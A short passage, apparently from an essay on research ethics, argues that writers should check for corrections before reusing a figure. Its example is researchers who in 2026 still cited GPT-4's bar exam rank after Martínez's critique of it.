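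It is reasonable to ask writers to search for a correction before they reuse a figure and to fix a post if a reader points one out, but not to monitor every old post for years. The search takes a few minutes, and it would have led the researchers who were still citing GPT-4's bar exam rank in 2026 to Martínez's critique.
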